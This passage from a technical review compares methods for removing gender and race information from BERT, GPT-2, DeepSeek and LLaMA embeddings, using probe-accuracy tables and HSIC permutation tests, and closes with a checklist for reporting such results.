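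To measure leakage, they trained a neural network with five hidden layers of 128 units from three random starting points and reported the highest accuracy of the three runs. Many earlier studies used a single hidden layer of 100 units, and they argue that such a weak probe makes removal look more effective than it is. The table compares the methods on Bias in Bios at about the same gender accuracy for each language model. The majority rate for gender is 53.7 percent, and all figures are approximate percentages.

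| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 (unsupervised), 61 (supervised) |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The gaps on BERT, 18 and 13 points, are much too large to be sampling error, and the comparison is properly made at equal leakage. The results on tweets were closer. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the new method, which had no task labels, did only about as well as supervised Obliviator.

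The main weakness of the primary comparison by Simai and colleagues is that it used only neural networks as attackers. Neural networks sometimes miss information, which is why Akbari and colleagues had included support vector classifiers.

### Further probes and a permutation test

Simai and colleagues tried three other kinds of probe on their own embeddings. The table gives the accuracy for the sensitive attribute in percent.

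| Probe | Biographies, gender | Mention tweets, race | Sentiment tweets, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rate | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector classifier | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the biographies, the probes give nearly the same leakage readings, which supports the main result. On the mention tweets, leakage above chance was more than twice as high when measured with the nearest-neighbour vote as with the neural network.

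They also ran permutation tests of HSIC on the two sets of tweets. For each sample size, they drew 20 samples and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5 percent level. If the code were independent of race, the test would reject in about one sample out of 20.

| People per sample | Mention tweets, rejections out of 20 | Sentiment tweets, rejections out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
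| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

The test rejected independence every time for the original BERT embeddings, even with 1,000 people. The results for 5,000 people clearly show that the new codes still depend on race in both datasets.

The probes and the HSIC test agree only in part. On the mention tweets, both detect remaining information about race, but the HSIC test needs far more than 1,000 people to do so reliably. A probe accuracy of 57.3 percent would be clearly significant with 1,000 people in the test set. The nearest-neighbour vote had the advantage of a separate training set, while the HSIC test had only the sample itself. The HSIC test also uses the quantity that training had lowered, so it tends to favour this method.

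On the sentiment tweets, every probe scored within about a point of the majority rate, yet the test rejected independence in half of the larger samples. The dependence may be too weak to help predict an individual's race. But because the groups are unequal, balanced accuracy or AUC could also reveal leakage that ordinary accuracy does not.

The size of HSIC is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do. On the mention tweets, removal reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84. In Akbari and colleagues' tests, an attacker could predict race from the original embeddings with about 80 percent accuracy, so removal reduced the attacker's advantage over chance from about 30 points to 7, a factor of only about four.

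Simai and colleagues did not report these extra probes or the permutation test for Obliviator. Obliviator clearly does better against the neural networks in the main comparison, but it is still unknown whether its full lead would hold against the other attackers.

### What a comparable report should state

- The starting embeddings, the version of the dataset, the group sizes and how strongly S is associated with the task.
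- The number of coordinates after removal and any rescaling.
- For MMD, the kernel, bandwidth rule, estimator and sample size, whether the value is squared, and the result of a permutation test.
- For probes, every type and setting tried, the number of restarts and labelled people, how the data were split, and whether the score is an average or a maximum.
- The chance level, with balanced accuracy or AUC and a confidence interval.
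- Leakage and utility for the same trained models at several strengths of removal, and the rule for choosing which runs to report.
- The quantity that training minimised, and at least one reading from a different kind of measure.
- Whether the figures for competing methods come from the original papers or from new runs with equal tuning.
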